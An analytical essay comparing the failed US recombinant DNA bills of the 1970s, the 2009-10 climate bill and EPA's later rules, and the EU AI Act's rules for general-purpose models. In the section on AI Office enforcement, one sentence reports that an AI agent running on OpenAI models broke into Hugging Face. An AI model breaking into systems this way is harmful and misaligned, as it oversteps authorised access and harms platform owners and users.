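Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, as *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts, and in 1975 he co-sponsored an unsuccessful bill to create a commission to study scientific breakthroughs. In April 1977 he introduced the Carter administration's bill, S. 1217, and then rewrote it heavily. In the House, Representative Paul Rogers led work on a milder bill and, after it stalled, on a two-year interim measure, H.R. 11192.

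| | NIH guidelines (1976) | S. 1217 as introduced | S. 1217 as Kennedy revised it | H.R. 11192 (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers with NIH money | All laboratories | All laboratories | All laboratories |
| Who sets the rules | NIH director | Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare | Commission of 11, six from outside biological research | Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare |
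| Enforcement | Loss of grants | Licences, registration of projects, inspectors | Licences, inspectors, fines | Inspectors, $5,000 fines, court orders, loss of grants |
| Stricter local rules | Unaffected | Survive if the secretary grants an exemption | Mostly survive | Survive only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

All the versions of the legislation took their safety standards from the NIH guidelines, at least at first. They differed from the guidelines mainly in their coverage of private laboratories and in who could change the rules. Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on H.R. 11192, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that Congress, the White House, NIH and most scientists had always agreed that the guidelines should apply to everyone. For them, the realistic alternative to a law was therefore that companies could ignore the rules.

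Many researchers saw local rules as the alternative to a federal law. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that in the spring of 1977 they were urging Congress to set uniform national standards, because Cambridge and other communities had begun to write their own. A uniform law would help them only if it overrode stricter local rules, and Harvard lobbied hard for that. *Red Tape and DNA*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that Kennedy supported local powers. In March 1978 the House committee approved H.R. 11192, which set two conditions for stricter local rules. Harvard's consultant said the university was pleased, according to *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*.

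In 1977 the Environmental Law Reporter described a near consensus that federal legislation would eventually come. In *Legislating the Laboratories*, the New York Times reporter Walter Sullivan wrote that many researchers were resigned to it, and that their fear of ill-informed local rules had persuaded them that the House bill was the best they could hope for. They were too pessimistic, since the two major bills that got through committee, one in each house, never reached a floor vote, and a narrower bill in 1980 got no further.

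### Why Congress passed nothing

The evidence of danger weakened while Congress was considering the bills. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that laboratory work could not make K-12, the standard research strain of E. coli, cause epidemics. Tests on human volunteers, described at the meeting, suggested that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Fredrickson later admitted that the specialists in infection who might have pointed this out earlier had played little part in writing the guidelines.

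Scientists also lobbied. At two conferences that summer, 277 researchers signed protests against the bills. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, helped more than two dozen scientific groups agree on a common set of principles. They objected most to Kennedy's commission, which the Senate committee estimated would need 50 inspectors and cost about $3.6 million in its first year. They objected much less to the House bill.

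Zimmerman gave more weight to procedure. He wrote that the bills contained so much administrative detail that members buried them in amendments, and that scientists misunderstood administrative law. He was defending his own committee's work, but his draft shows how hard one of the disputes was to settle. He predicted that the clause on local rules would be debated most intensely, because universities wanted a strong federal override and environmental groups wanted none.

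Support did not decline steadily. In the autumn of 1977, news broke that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned an insulin gene with a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. At a Senate hearing in November, Senator Adlai Stevenson III warned the researchers that if laws followed, they would be responsible for bringing those laws on all their peers. Fredrickson privately concluded that without a mild federal law within six months, he would have to give up on self-regulation. He soon endorsed H.R. 11192. The guidelines survived even though the bill failed.

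Existing law offered another partial solution to the problem of private companies. In late 1977 officials considered using an old public health law against communicable disease to extend the guidelines to everyone. They decided that this would work legally but would set a bad precedent. A year later Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education, and welfare, instead asked the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators to use the powers they already had over private research. Fredrickson thought this had been a helpful alternative to a new law.

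### How the rules were relaxed

The first guidelines included no procedure for revising them, and they hardly changed for two and a half years. Califano's department took months to clear the revision, partly because his staff wanted to satisfy critics who complained about process. The new version took effect in January 1979. It exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others, and set out how NIH could make further changes. Califano also added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists.

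After that, NIH loosened the rules almost every year. In January 1980 it lowered the containment levels for much of the work with K-12, which accounted for about 80 per cent of studies, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In 1982 NIH's committee rejected this by 17 votes to 3, in favour of a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

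A statute might have been slower to loosen, since repealing one takes another act of Congress. But H.R. 11192 would have expired after two years, and both it and S. 1217 as introduced let the secretary revise the standards. Outdated rules would have been more likely to persist under Kennedy's commission, which would have had its own staff and licensing system to maintain.

### Did the warning cause the alarm?

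This looks like a case of feeding, in which a warning about a danger leads to laws that the people who gave the warning do not want. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA until the Asilomar meeting and then filled with scare headlines. Kennedy held his first hearing two months after the meeting. Watson came to regret the call for caution, and Fredrickson wrote that the scientists' honourable decision led to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation".

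The rules themselves also seem to have contributed. After Asilomar, scientists asked their universities to build the secure laboratories they now needed, and some of these requests led to local political fights, for example in Cambridge and Ann Arbor. The Cambridge council defined its moratorium using NIH's own categories, P3 and P4.

Historians disagree about how much the warning mattered. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* argues that the controversy built on a debate, under way since the 1960s, about whether biologists would redesign human beings, and that much of the public saw recombinant DNA as the realisation of those hopes and fears. Some of the alarm would therefore have come anyway, once the technique succeeded. But this does not explain why newspapers and Kennedy took up the issue when they did. The warning probably made the legislation come sooner and focused it on laboratory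 accidents, which the public had not been especially worried about. Without the warning, the alarm might have come later, when scientists had more evidence of safety but no guidelines to offer.

### Did the guidelines prevent the laws?

The argument for displacement, the opposite effect, is strongest in Cambridge. The review board had to recommend something, and it could choose existing detailed rules over a ban. In Congress the effect is harder to see. All twelve bills came after the guidelines, and their sponsors' main complaint was that the guidelines left out private companies. The evidence about K-12 and the scale of the lobbying changed during 1977, and both changes might have weakened the bills even without the guidelines. Still, the guidelines made it easier for legislators to drop the bills, because doing so did not leave the research unregulated.

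Susan Wright is more sceptical in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), which traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. In Wright's view, treating the issue as a technical one for biologists to handle served the interests of leading researchers and industry. If so, those interests might have defeated the bills whatever the guidelines contained.

Whether the guidelines were worth having depends on what they are compared with. Compared with no rules, they slowed useful research to prevent accidents that never happened. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that three decades of work produced no new epidemic pathogen. Fredrickson objected to using this against the scientists at Asilomar, who couldn't have known it. Even for a biologist who was sure the experiments were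 harmless, the guidelines were better than what critics were threatening in 1976, including local bans.

In April 1977, a biologist who expected every university town to follow Cambridge in passing its own rules had good reason to want a federal law. By the end of 1978, the same biologist had little to gain from one. NIH was relaxing its rules, and although several states and towns had passed laws, the feared patchwork of local rules had not stopped the research.

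### The questions Asilomar left out

For people who wanted the public to decide what biologists should do, the guidelines may have taken the place of something better. Science for the People sent an open letter to Asilomar, arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is this model of scientists governing themselves, more than any specific rule.

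Lewis (2009) defends the narrow agenda, arguing that the meeting succeeded because its organisers dealt only with how to keep the technique from endangering public health, a question that science could in principle answer and that had to be settled before research could continue. This is a good reason to leave ethics out of a meeting of 150 biologists lasting less than four days, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the law. When Kennedy introduced S. 1217, he asked for a separate study of the ethical, social and legal implications of the research. H.R. 11192 would have created a commission, with no regulatory power, to consider the long-term uses of all genetic manipulation, but the bill never became law.

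## The US climate bill of 2009–10 and the threat of agency regulation

In 2009 and 2010 Congress considered a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Its supporters argued that companies would face regulation even if the bill failed, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would impose its own rules under an older law. The administration announced this in advance, whereas the biologists of 1977 had to guess what would happen if Congress did nothing. The bill failed, and we can now compare the announcement with what happened over the next sixteen years.

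### The argument for the bill

The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires EPA to limit air pollutants that endanger public health or welfare. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act and told the agency to decide from the science whether they were dangerous. If EPA decided they were (an endangerment finding), it would have to set standards for new vehicles. Large factories and power plants would then need permits, because the Act requires permits for any pollutant EPA regulates.

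In April 2008 John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, held a hearing on EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases. In *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell* (2008), he said members of both parties seemed to assume that these gases would go unregulated without a new law. He doubted it, because environmental groups would sue even an administration that did not want to act. He asked his colleagues to compare a climate bill with the rules EPA could impose, and warned of a "glorious mess", according to WardsAuto's *Dingell Resubmits Cap-and-Trade to Help Regulate Greenhouse-Gas Emissions*.

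Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced their bill in May 2009. It would have set a yearly cap on emissions from sources that produced about 85 per cent of the US total, and issued permits up to that amount, each good for one ton. Companies could trade permits, so a firm that could cut emissions cheaply would cut more and sell the permits it did not need. They could also use offsets, credits for reductions outside the cap, such as those from planting trees or protecting a forest abroad. *Climate Change*, a comparison by the Congressional Research Service, gives the bill's goals for the whole economy as cuts from 2005 levels of 20 per cent by 2020, 42 per cent by 2030 and 83 per cent by 2050. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats against it and eight Republicans in favour.

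The threat of EPA rules became the main argument for winning over senators. In a newspaper article, *Yes We Can (Pass Climate Change Legislation)*, the Democratic senator Kerry and the Republican senator Graham (2009) predicted that EPA rules would probably be tougher than the bill and would lack its job protections and investment incentives. They told opponents that "killing a Senate bill is not success", because industry would later rush to ask Congress for the help it could get now.

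EPA issued its endangerment finding on 7 December 2009. The next day a White House economic official told reporters that if Congress did not act, EPA would have to regulate in a "command-and-control way", telling each polluter what to do instead of letting companies trade, and that this would create even more uncertainty for business (Fox News). EPA's head, Lisa Jackson, took a softer line in Copenhagen a day later, saying that the agency's powers would complement legislation and that this was a "both-and" moment.

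Some companies made the same argument as the administration. John Rowe, the chief executive of the electricity company Exelon, said in May 2010 that "Inaction is a vote for our current chaotic approach". According to Exelon (2010), Rowe expected a carbon price to add 3 to 5 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, while subsidies and mandates could add as much as 10. Exelon was the country's largest nuclear operator and stood to gain from a carbon price, which explains why Rowe was keener on one than the owners of coal plants were, though it doesn't make his comparison wrong. The head of Duke Energy, which burned a lot of coal, also wanted a law. He warned that existing rules on other pollutants might force up to a third of coal-fired plants to close, and that without a clear carbon policy companies would replace them with natural gas.

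Like the highway department with its old bridge, the bill's supporters were relying on a bad reversion point.

### The powers the bill would have removed

Industry would accept the bill's costs only if the bill removed the threat of EPA regulation, so its sponsors wrote limits on EPA's authority into the text. The Congressional Research Service counted five main ways EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. The House bill would have removed three of them by barring EPA from setting a national limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, treating the gases as hazardous pollutants, or using a provision on pollution that crosses borders. Factories and power plants also would not have needed permits solely because of their greenhouse gas emissions. Friends of the Earth's *Waxman-Markey Strips EPA of Clean Air Act Authority to Fight Global Warming* (2009) pointed to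 a further clause that would have barred EPA from setting technology standards for any source under the cap.

The bill left EPA its power over vehicles and let it set performance standards for some sources outside the cap. A first Senate bill kept more of the agency's powers, exempting only sources that emitted less than 25,000 tons a year from the permit rules. The draft that John Kerry, Lindsey Graham and Joe Lieberman circulated in March 2010 would again have removed most of these powers, and would also have overridden state and regional trading programmes. *Senate Dems, states wary of draft bill's pre-emption language* (Bravender 2010) reports that Lieberman defended this as giving business the predictability it needed, while Senator Dianne Feinstein did not want the bill to preempt EPA "from anything". Congress later faced a similar trade over state AI laws.

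Some environmental groups thought that losing these powers made the bill worse than no bill. Friends of the Earth argued that if the permit market failed or ran into delays, as Europe's had, EPA could not "step into the breach". The group also doubted that Congress would repair a bad law, arguing that a single industry had blocked better fuel economy standards for thirty years and that this bill would give every major industry a reason to resist changes. The Center for Biological Diversity said that the bill repealed the laws that could act as a backstop, and later called any such limit on the Clean Air Act a "deal-killer".

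The environmental movement was badly split over the bill. The League of Conservation Voters said it would not support the re-election of any House member who voted no, while Friends of the Earth campaigned to block the bill and Greenpeace opposed it as it stood. Common Dreams (2009), a progressive news site, reported both sides and sympathised with the opponents. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, called the bill "a step backward". He said that if political reality did not allow a stronger one, the first task for Democrats in Congress was to "expand what is politically possible".

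Blackwelder hoped for a stronger bill, but his own group's analysis gave reason to doubt that one would follow if this bill failed. Friends of the Earth had argued that Congress would probably never strengthen a weak law, given how hard it was to pass a good one even with a Democratic majority, a supportive president and public demand for change. So the opponents' case depended mostly on whether EPA would use its powers and the courts would let it.

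### Why the threat did not work

A Senate committee approved its version on 5 November 2009, but the sponsors never had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. Graham withdrew in late April 2010, complaining that Democratic leaders meant to take up immigration first. Kerry and Lieberman published a draft without him in May, and in July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on a cap. The bill the House had passed never came to a vote in the Senate.

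The threat of EPA regulation gave senators a reason to vote for the bill, but it also made it easier for them not to. EPA proposed permit rules for large emitters on 30 September 2009, the same day Kerry introduced the first Senate bill. UPI's *Climate bill could face tough road in the Senate* (2009) quoted Patrick Michaels of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that the proposal gave many senators cover to kill the bill. A senator who wanted some action on climate could leave it to EPA, and one who feared higher energy prices could blame the agency for them.

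Senators could also try to block EPA regulation, the alternative to the bill. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, proposed a resolution to overturn the endangerment finding, and her office warned in an article that EPA's rules would raise energy prices and endanger jobs. Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia, wanted to delay the rules for power plants and factories by two years. Murkowski's resolution failed in June 2010 by 47 votes to 53, with all the Republicans and six Democrats in favour. The vote showed industry that it needed only a few more senators to remove the threat of regulation without accepting a cap.

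In April 2011, after Republicans had won control, the House voted 255–172 to take away EPA's authority over greenhouse gases, but the measure did not pass the Senate. In the Office of Senator Markey's *Legislation Would Substitute Politics for Science*, Waxman and Markey defended powers that their own bill would have cut back. Their positions were consistent, because the powers would have been a backup to the bill's cap but were the only federal limit on these emissions without one.

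### What became of the threatened rules

EPA began by issuing the first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in April 2010. In 2011 it started requiring permits for greenhouse gas emissions from the largest factories and power plants, though the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it could not require a plant to get a permit because of those emissions alone. Specialists expected EPA to regulate existing power plants next. Resources for the Future, a research institute that studies environmental economics, wrote in *Greenhouse Gas Regulation under the Clean Air Act* (2011) that this "appears inevitable" unless Congress stepped in. EPA later tried three times to regulate those plants.

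| Rule for existing power plants | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Power Plan (2015) | Partly a shift from coal to gas and renewable energy | Supreme Court suspended it in 2016; EPA repealed it in 2019 |
| Affordable Clean Energy Rule (2019) | Modest efficiency improvements at each coal plant | Appeals court rejected it in 2021; EPA replaced it in 2024 |
| Carbon Pollution Standards (2024) | For coal plants staying open longest, capture of 90% of their carbon dioxide | EPA repealed the rules for existing plants in September 2026 |

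No existing power plant ever had to cut its carbon dioxide under any of these rules. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan by five votes to four on 9 February 2016, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful and four days before Justice Antonin Scalia, one of the five, died. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Court ruled that EPA could not base emission limits on moving generation from coal to cleaner sources, as the plan had done. It relied on the major questions doctrine, which holds that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan noted that market forces had already led the industry to meet the plan's national target through the same kind of shift.

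Two months after that decision, in August 2022, Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, but it contained no cap. It offered tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars and other clean technology, and no Republican voted for it. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended the credits for buying electric cars and began to phase out those for new wind and solar farms.

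On 12 February 2026 EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its argument was mainly legal. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains that EPA now reads the Clean Air Act as giving it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, relying partly on West Virginia v. EPA. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week, and a coalition led by state attorneys general sued in March. Their cases were still pending on 19 November, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026).

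The September 2026 repeal for power plants rests on narrower grounds, chiefly that carbon capture is unproven at the required scale and costs too much. But EPA has also proposed to find that it lacks any authority over power plants' greenhouse gases (National Law Review, *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards*, 2026). If the courts accept that reading, a later administration could not simply reissue the rules. For now, some limits on new plants remain.

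### How good the forecasts were

Supporters of the bill were right that EPA would regulate emissions without it. The agency regulated cars within a year and spent more than a decade trying to regulate power plants. But they were wrong that the rules would be tougher than the bill. The Clean Power Plan aimed to cut the power sector's emissions 32 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030, while the bill aimed for 42 per cent across the whole economy. Supporters were also wrong about how industry would respond. Opponents of the rules went to court, and those who wanted incentives got them in 2022 without accepting a cap.

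The supporters could have foreseen part of this. In 2008 federal courts threw out two of the previous administration's power-plant rules, one on smog and soot and the other on mercury (National Journal, 2010). A realistic forecast in 2009 was that rules for cars were nearly certain, and that rules for existing power plants were likely but might well fail in court or after an election. That forecast would still have been a reason to pass the bill, though a weaker one for an owner of coal plants.

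Suppose such an owner expected the bill to cost 10 and EPA's rules to cost 20 if they ever took effect. The bill is the better deal only if the rules have more than an even chance of taking effect. In 2010, EPA had recently lost twice in court and the Senate was almost willing to block it, so reasonable people could have put that chance above or below one half. The coal owners who refused the bill ended up avoiding both costs. But that depended on a 5–4 Supreme Court vote in the last week of a justice's life and the election of a president who opposed the rules, so it doesn't prove that they judged the odds well.

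Of the companies' forecasts, Rowe's came closest to what happened without the bill. He expected subsidies and mandates, which is largely what the country got. The head of Duke was right that gas would replace much of the coal. Neither forecast depended on EPA imposing carbon limits on existing plants.

Some early evidence supported the environmental opponents. Burtraw, Fraas and Richardson (2011), in *Greenhouse Gas Regulation under the Clean Air Act*, judged that a 10 per cent cut from 2005 levels was plausible under the Act. Burtraw and Woerman (2012), in *US Status on Climate Change Mitigation*, estimated that the country was on course for a 16.3 per cent cut by 2020 without the bill, counting state policies and electricity market changes as well as expected EPA rules. That forecast was reasonable. Emissions were roughly 13 per cent below 2005 levels in 2019 and roughly 21 per cent below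 in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy.

Burtraw and Woerman (2012) also concluded that domestic emissions in 2020 would probably be lower without the bill than with it. They estimated that the bill would have reduced emissions by about 30 per cent, but that two-thirds of the reduction would have come from offsets, leaving about 10 per cent from the capped companies. Companies would also have saved many of their permits and used them to emit more later. A cap limits how far emissions can rise, but it also lets companies sell the permits they don't need. If cheap gas closes a coal plant, the owner can sell the plant's permits to another company, which can then emit more. Without a cap, the closure lowers total emissions.

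Whether this proves the opponents right depends on the offsets. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so if the offsets were genuine, 30 per cent was much better than 16.3, at least until companies used their saved permits. If most of them were worthless, as many environmentalists suspected, the bill offered little more by 2020 than the country was going to achieve anyway. In that case, its value lay in the later caps, which would have kept falling until 2050.

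The same comparison shows how little the opponents were protecting. The bill would not have touched EPA's power over vehicles, so the car standards cannot count as a benefit of defeating it. The power it would have removed was mainly over factories and power plants, where EPA ended up achieving least. Friends of the Earth could not have known that in June 2009, but it did know that it was asking people to rely on an agency whose recent power-plant rules had failed in court, and on future presidents who might not want to use the powers at all.

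The opponents would now have good reason to accept the trade. Members of Congress have kept proposing carbon prices, as the Congressional Research Service's *Market-Based Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Legislation* (2024) shows, but none has become law. The backstop of agency regulation has mostly gone. A cap written by Congress would also have avoided the Supreme Court's main objection in 2022, that Congress had never clearly approved regulation on such a scale. Europe eventually fixed the permit market that Friends of the Earth had cited as a warning.

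It is less certain that the cap would have survived. Congress started cutting the 2022 subsidies after only three years, and a Republican majority might have repealed a cap in 2017. But the bill would have given free permits to utilities in every state, which would have lobbied to keep them. The health insurance law that the same Congress passed in 2010 survived an attempt at repeal in 2017, partly because so many people had come to depend on it. An opponent who thinks the cap had even a one in three chance of lasting should probably regret opposing the bill, although their opposition made little difference to the result, because the bill lacked the Senate votes to pass and most of the senators who opposed it thought it too strict.

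Supporters of a future climate bill cannot make the same threat unless the courts restore EPA's powers. The loss of those powers may also hurt industry. Companies have argued that federal law bars states and cities from suing them over climate damage, and that argument is harder to make if the Clean Air Act does not cover the problem. The Supreme Court has taken up the question in a case that communities in Boulder County, Colorado, brought against oil companies. If the communities win, companies that once refused a single national cap could face damages claims in many state courts.

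## The EU AI Act: adding rules for the most capable models to a law already under way

US senators who opposed the 2010 climate bill could hope to end up with no federal carbon limits on power plants, and existing plants did end up without them. In the European Union (EU), a general AI law was already under way. The European Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that can propose its laws, had put it forward in April 2021, and the member governments and the European Parliament were amending it. For people worried about AI catastrophes, the open question was whether the law would cover the most capable models, and on what terms.

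### A law about uses

The proposal regulated AI according to its use, in categories that Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting, explains in IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The proposal banned a few uses outright, such as scoring people for their general trustworthiness. It allowed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, if the provider met requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. The provider also had to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements before it goes on sale. Chatbots and some other systems had to disclose that they were AI. Spam filters faced no strict duties.

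Mazzini says the proposal had no rules for foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products, so a law that sorts systems by use has trouble classifying them. Under the proposal, if a small firm turned one into a tool for screening job applicants, the duties would fall on that firm, which might know little about how the model worked. Nobody would have to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

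### How the models entered the text

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and other groups pointed out the gap in a public consultation as early as August 2021, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk is the institute's head of European policy.

Governments at first went the other way. In November 2021, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate. Uuk counts Slovenia's draft as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI systems might need their own treatment, but the draft mentioned them in order to exempt them. The wording in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) says that supplying such a system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations".

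After taking over the presidency, France reversed this in May 2022. Its text, summarised in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), put some of the high-risk duties on providers of general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, announced that France was backing one of the institute's major positions. The institute had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants. The timing is consistent with a successful campaign, but France may have had its own reasons.

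In October 2022 ten civil-society groups, including the digital-rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, signed a letter asking for duties on providers of general-purpose AI. They argued that these companies were few and all rich, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council of the EU (2022) announced its negotiating position, which applied certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that other companies built into high-risk systems. The Commission would decide how to apply the requirements after a consultation and an impact assessment. The Council had nearly finished this text before ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers were already adding general-purpose AI to the law. However, the text dealt with the use of models for purposes such as hiring or lending, not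 with dangers from the models themselves.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In June the Parliament adopted a position with separate duties for foundation models, which would apply before anyone built the models into a product. Later that year the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned in a major speech that AI might cause human extinction, and in October President Biden signed an executive order with rules for the largest models. TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act* links the pause letter and Biden's order to the EU's decision to add the idea of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.

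### The three governments' objection

In November 2023, with the Council and the Parliament close to a deal, France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper, described in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology". Only eighteen months earlier, France had argued for including these systems in the law. Since then, the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had become serious developers of such models, and both lobbied against the rules.

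Groups that focused little on catastrophic risks also defended the rules. The human-rights organisation Amnesty International urged the three governments not to give in to the industry, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had already called for the EU to treat general-purpose models as high-risk. The Mozilla Foundation published that statement alongside similar remarks from its own president.

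Spain, which then held the Council presidency, looked for a compromise. Its note to the other governments, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), kept legal duties for the most capable models but let companies show compliance by following codes of practice. The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed. The deal kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy had asked for, but as a supplement to binding rules.

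### What the rules require

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

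The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about twelve days. The Spanish draft had set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, the figure in Biden's order. Its second test was whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model.

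Computing power is a rough measure of danger. Mazzini told IESE Insight that the drafters had to find a dividing line very quickly and that computing power offered the only somewhat clear one. GPT-4 fell above the threshold and GPT-3.5 below it. The Commission can move the threshold and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

Providers of models above the line have four further duties:

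- They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must report serious incidents to the authorities.
- They must protect the model against theft and attack.

These are close to the duties of a targeted law, and they sit inside a much broader one.

The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* reports that 13 independent experts wrote it after hearing from about 1,000 stakeholders. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. More than twenty companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused, and xAI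 signed only the safety and security chapter.

### One part in force, the other postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. The National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

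| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |
| Change made in 2026 | None | Most duties had been due on 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
| Enforcement so far | Formal requests for information | None, as the duties do not yet apply |

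The Commission could not enforce the model rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives it as 29 August.

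Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material. These requests come before any formal proceedings, so they don't yet show that the Commission will punish anyone.

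The AI Office has limited resources. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Days before the new enforcement powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. An association of small European technology firms complained that Europe had stayed silent. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

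### What critics say the Act costs

Most complaints about cost concern the high-risk provisions, which the EU has postponed. Mazzini said these provisions impose the greatest burden on companies. He adds in Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that complying could be prohibitively expensive for start-ups, especially before technical standards are agreed. BusinessEurope (2022), the main employers' federation, warned in December 2022, three months before the pause letter, that the Act's overall direction would significantly limit the use of AI in Europe.

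*Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post opposing the law on the economics blog Silicon Continent, describes an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to each child. He told its author that he would stay out of Europe. The Act treats such software as high-risk because it evaluates pupils and directs their learning, and it bans software that infers their emotions in class. The post also cites the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, who in 2025 called for the EU to suspend the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks.

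One entrepreneur's decision is an anecdote, and the post does not estimate a total. It notes that in the previous year American companies had produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, and argues that the Act seems designed to widen this gap. But the duties on models began only in August 2025, after those models had come out. Fear of future rules can hardly explain most of a gap that size, though it may have put some investors off.

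Defenders of the Act have several replies. Mazzini, though now a critic, told Spence that there was sound reasoning behind treating hiring software as high-risk, because past systems had been biased. Amnesty called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. The Commission originally argued that a single set of rules would prevent barriers between member states. If the realistic alternative to the Act was a collection of national AI laws, then its net cost to a company selling in ten countries is the cost of complying with one law minus the cost of complying with ten. This argument is weakened by the Act leaving much of the enforcement to national authorities, which may interpret it differently. The EU also conceded part of the critics' case with the 2026 delay, which spares companies the costliest duties for sixteen months or more.

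### Did the advocates make a difference?

People who campaigned for the model rules can say that they improved a law that was coming anyway. The claim that it was coming anyway is well supported. The Commission had been working on AI regulation since 2019, and its first draft included the high-risk categories. Silicon Continent blames alarm about ChatGPT for the rushed rules on models, but concedes that this alarm cannot explain the high-risk categories, because they are older.

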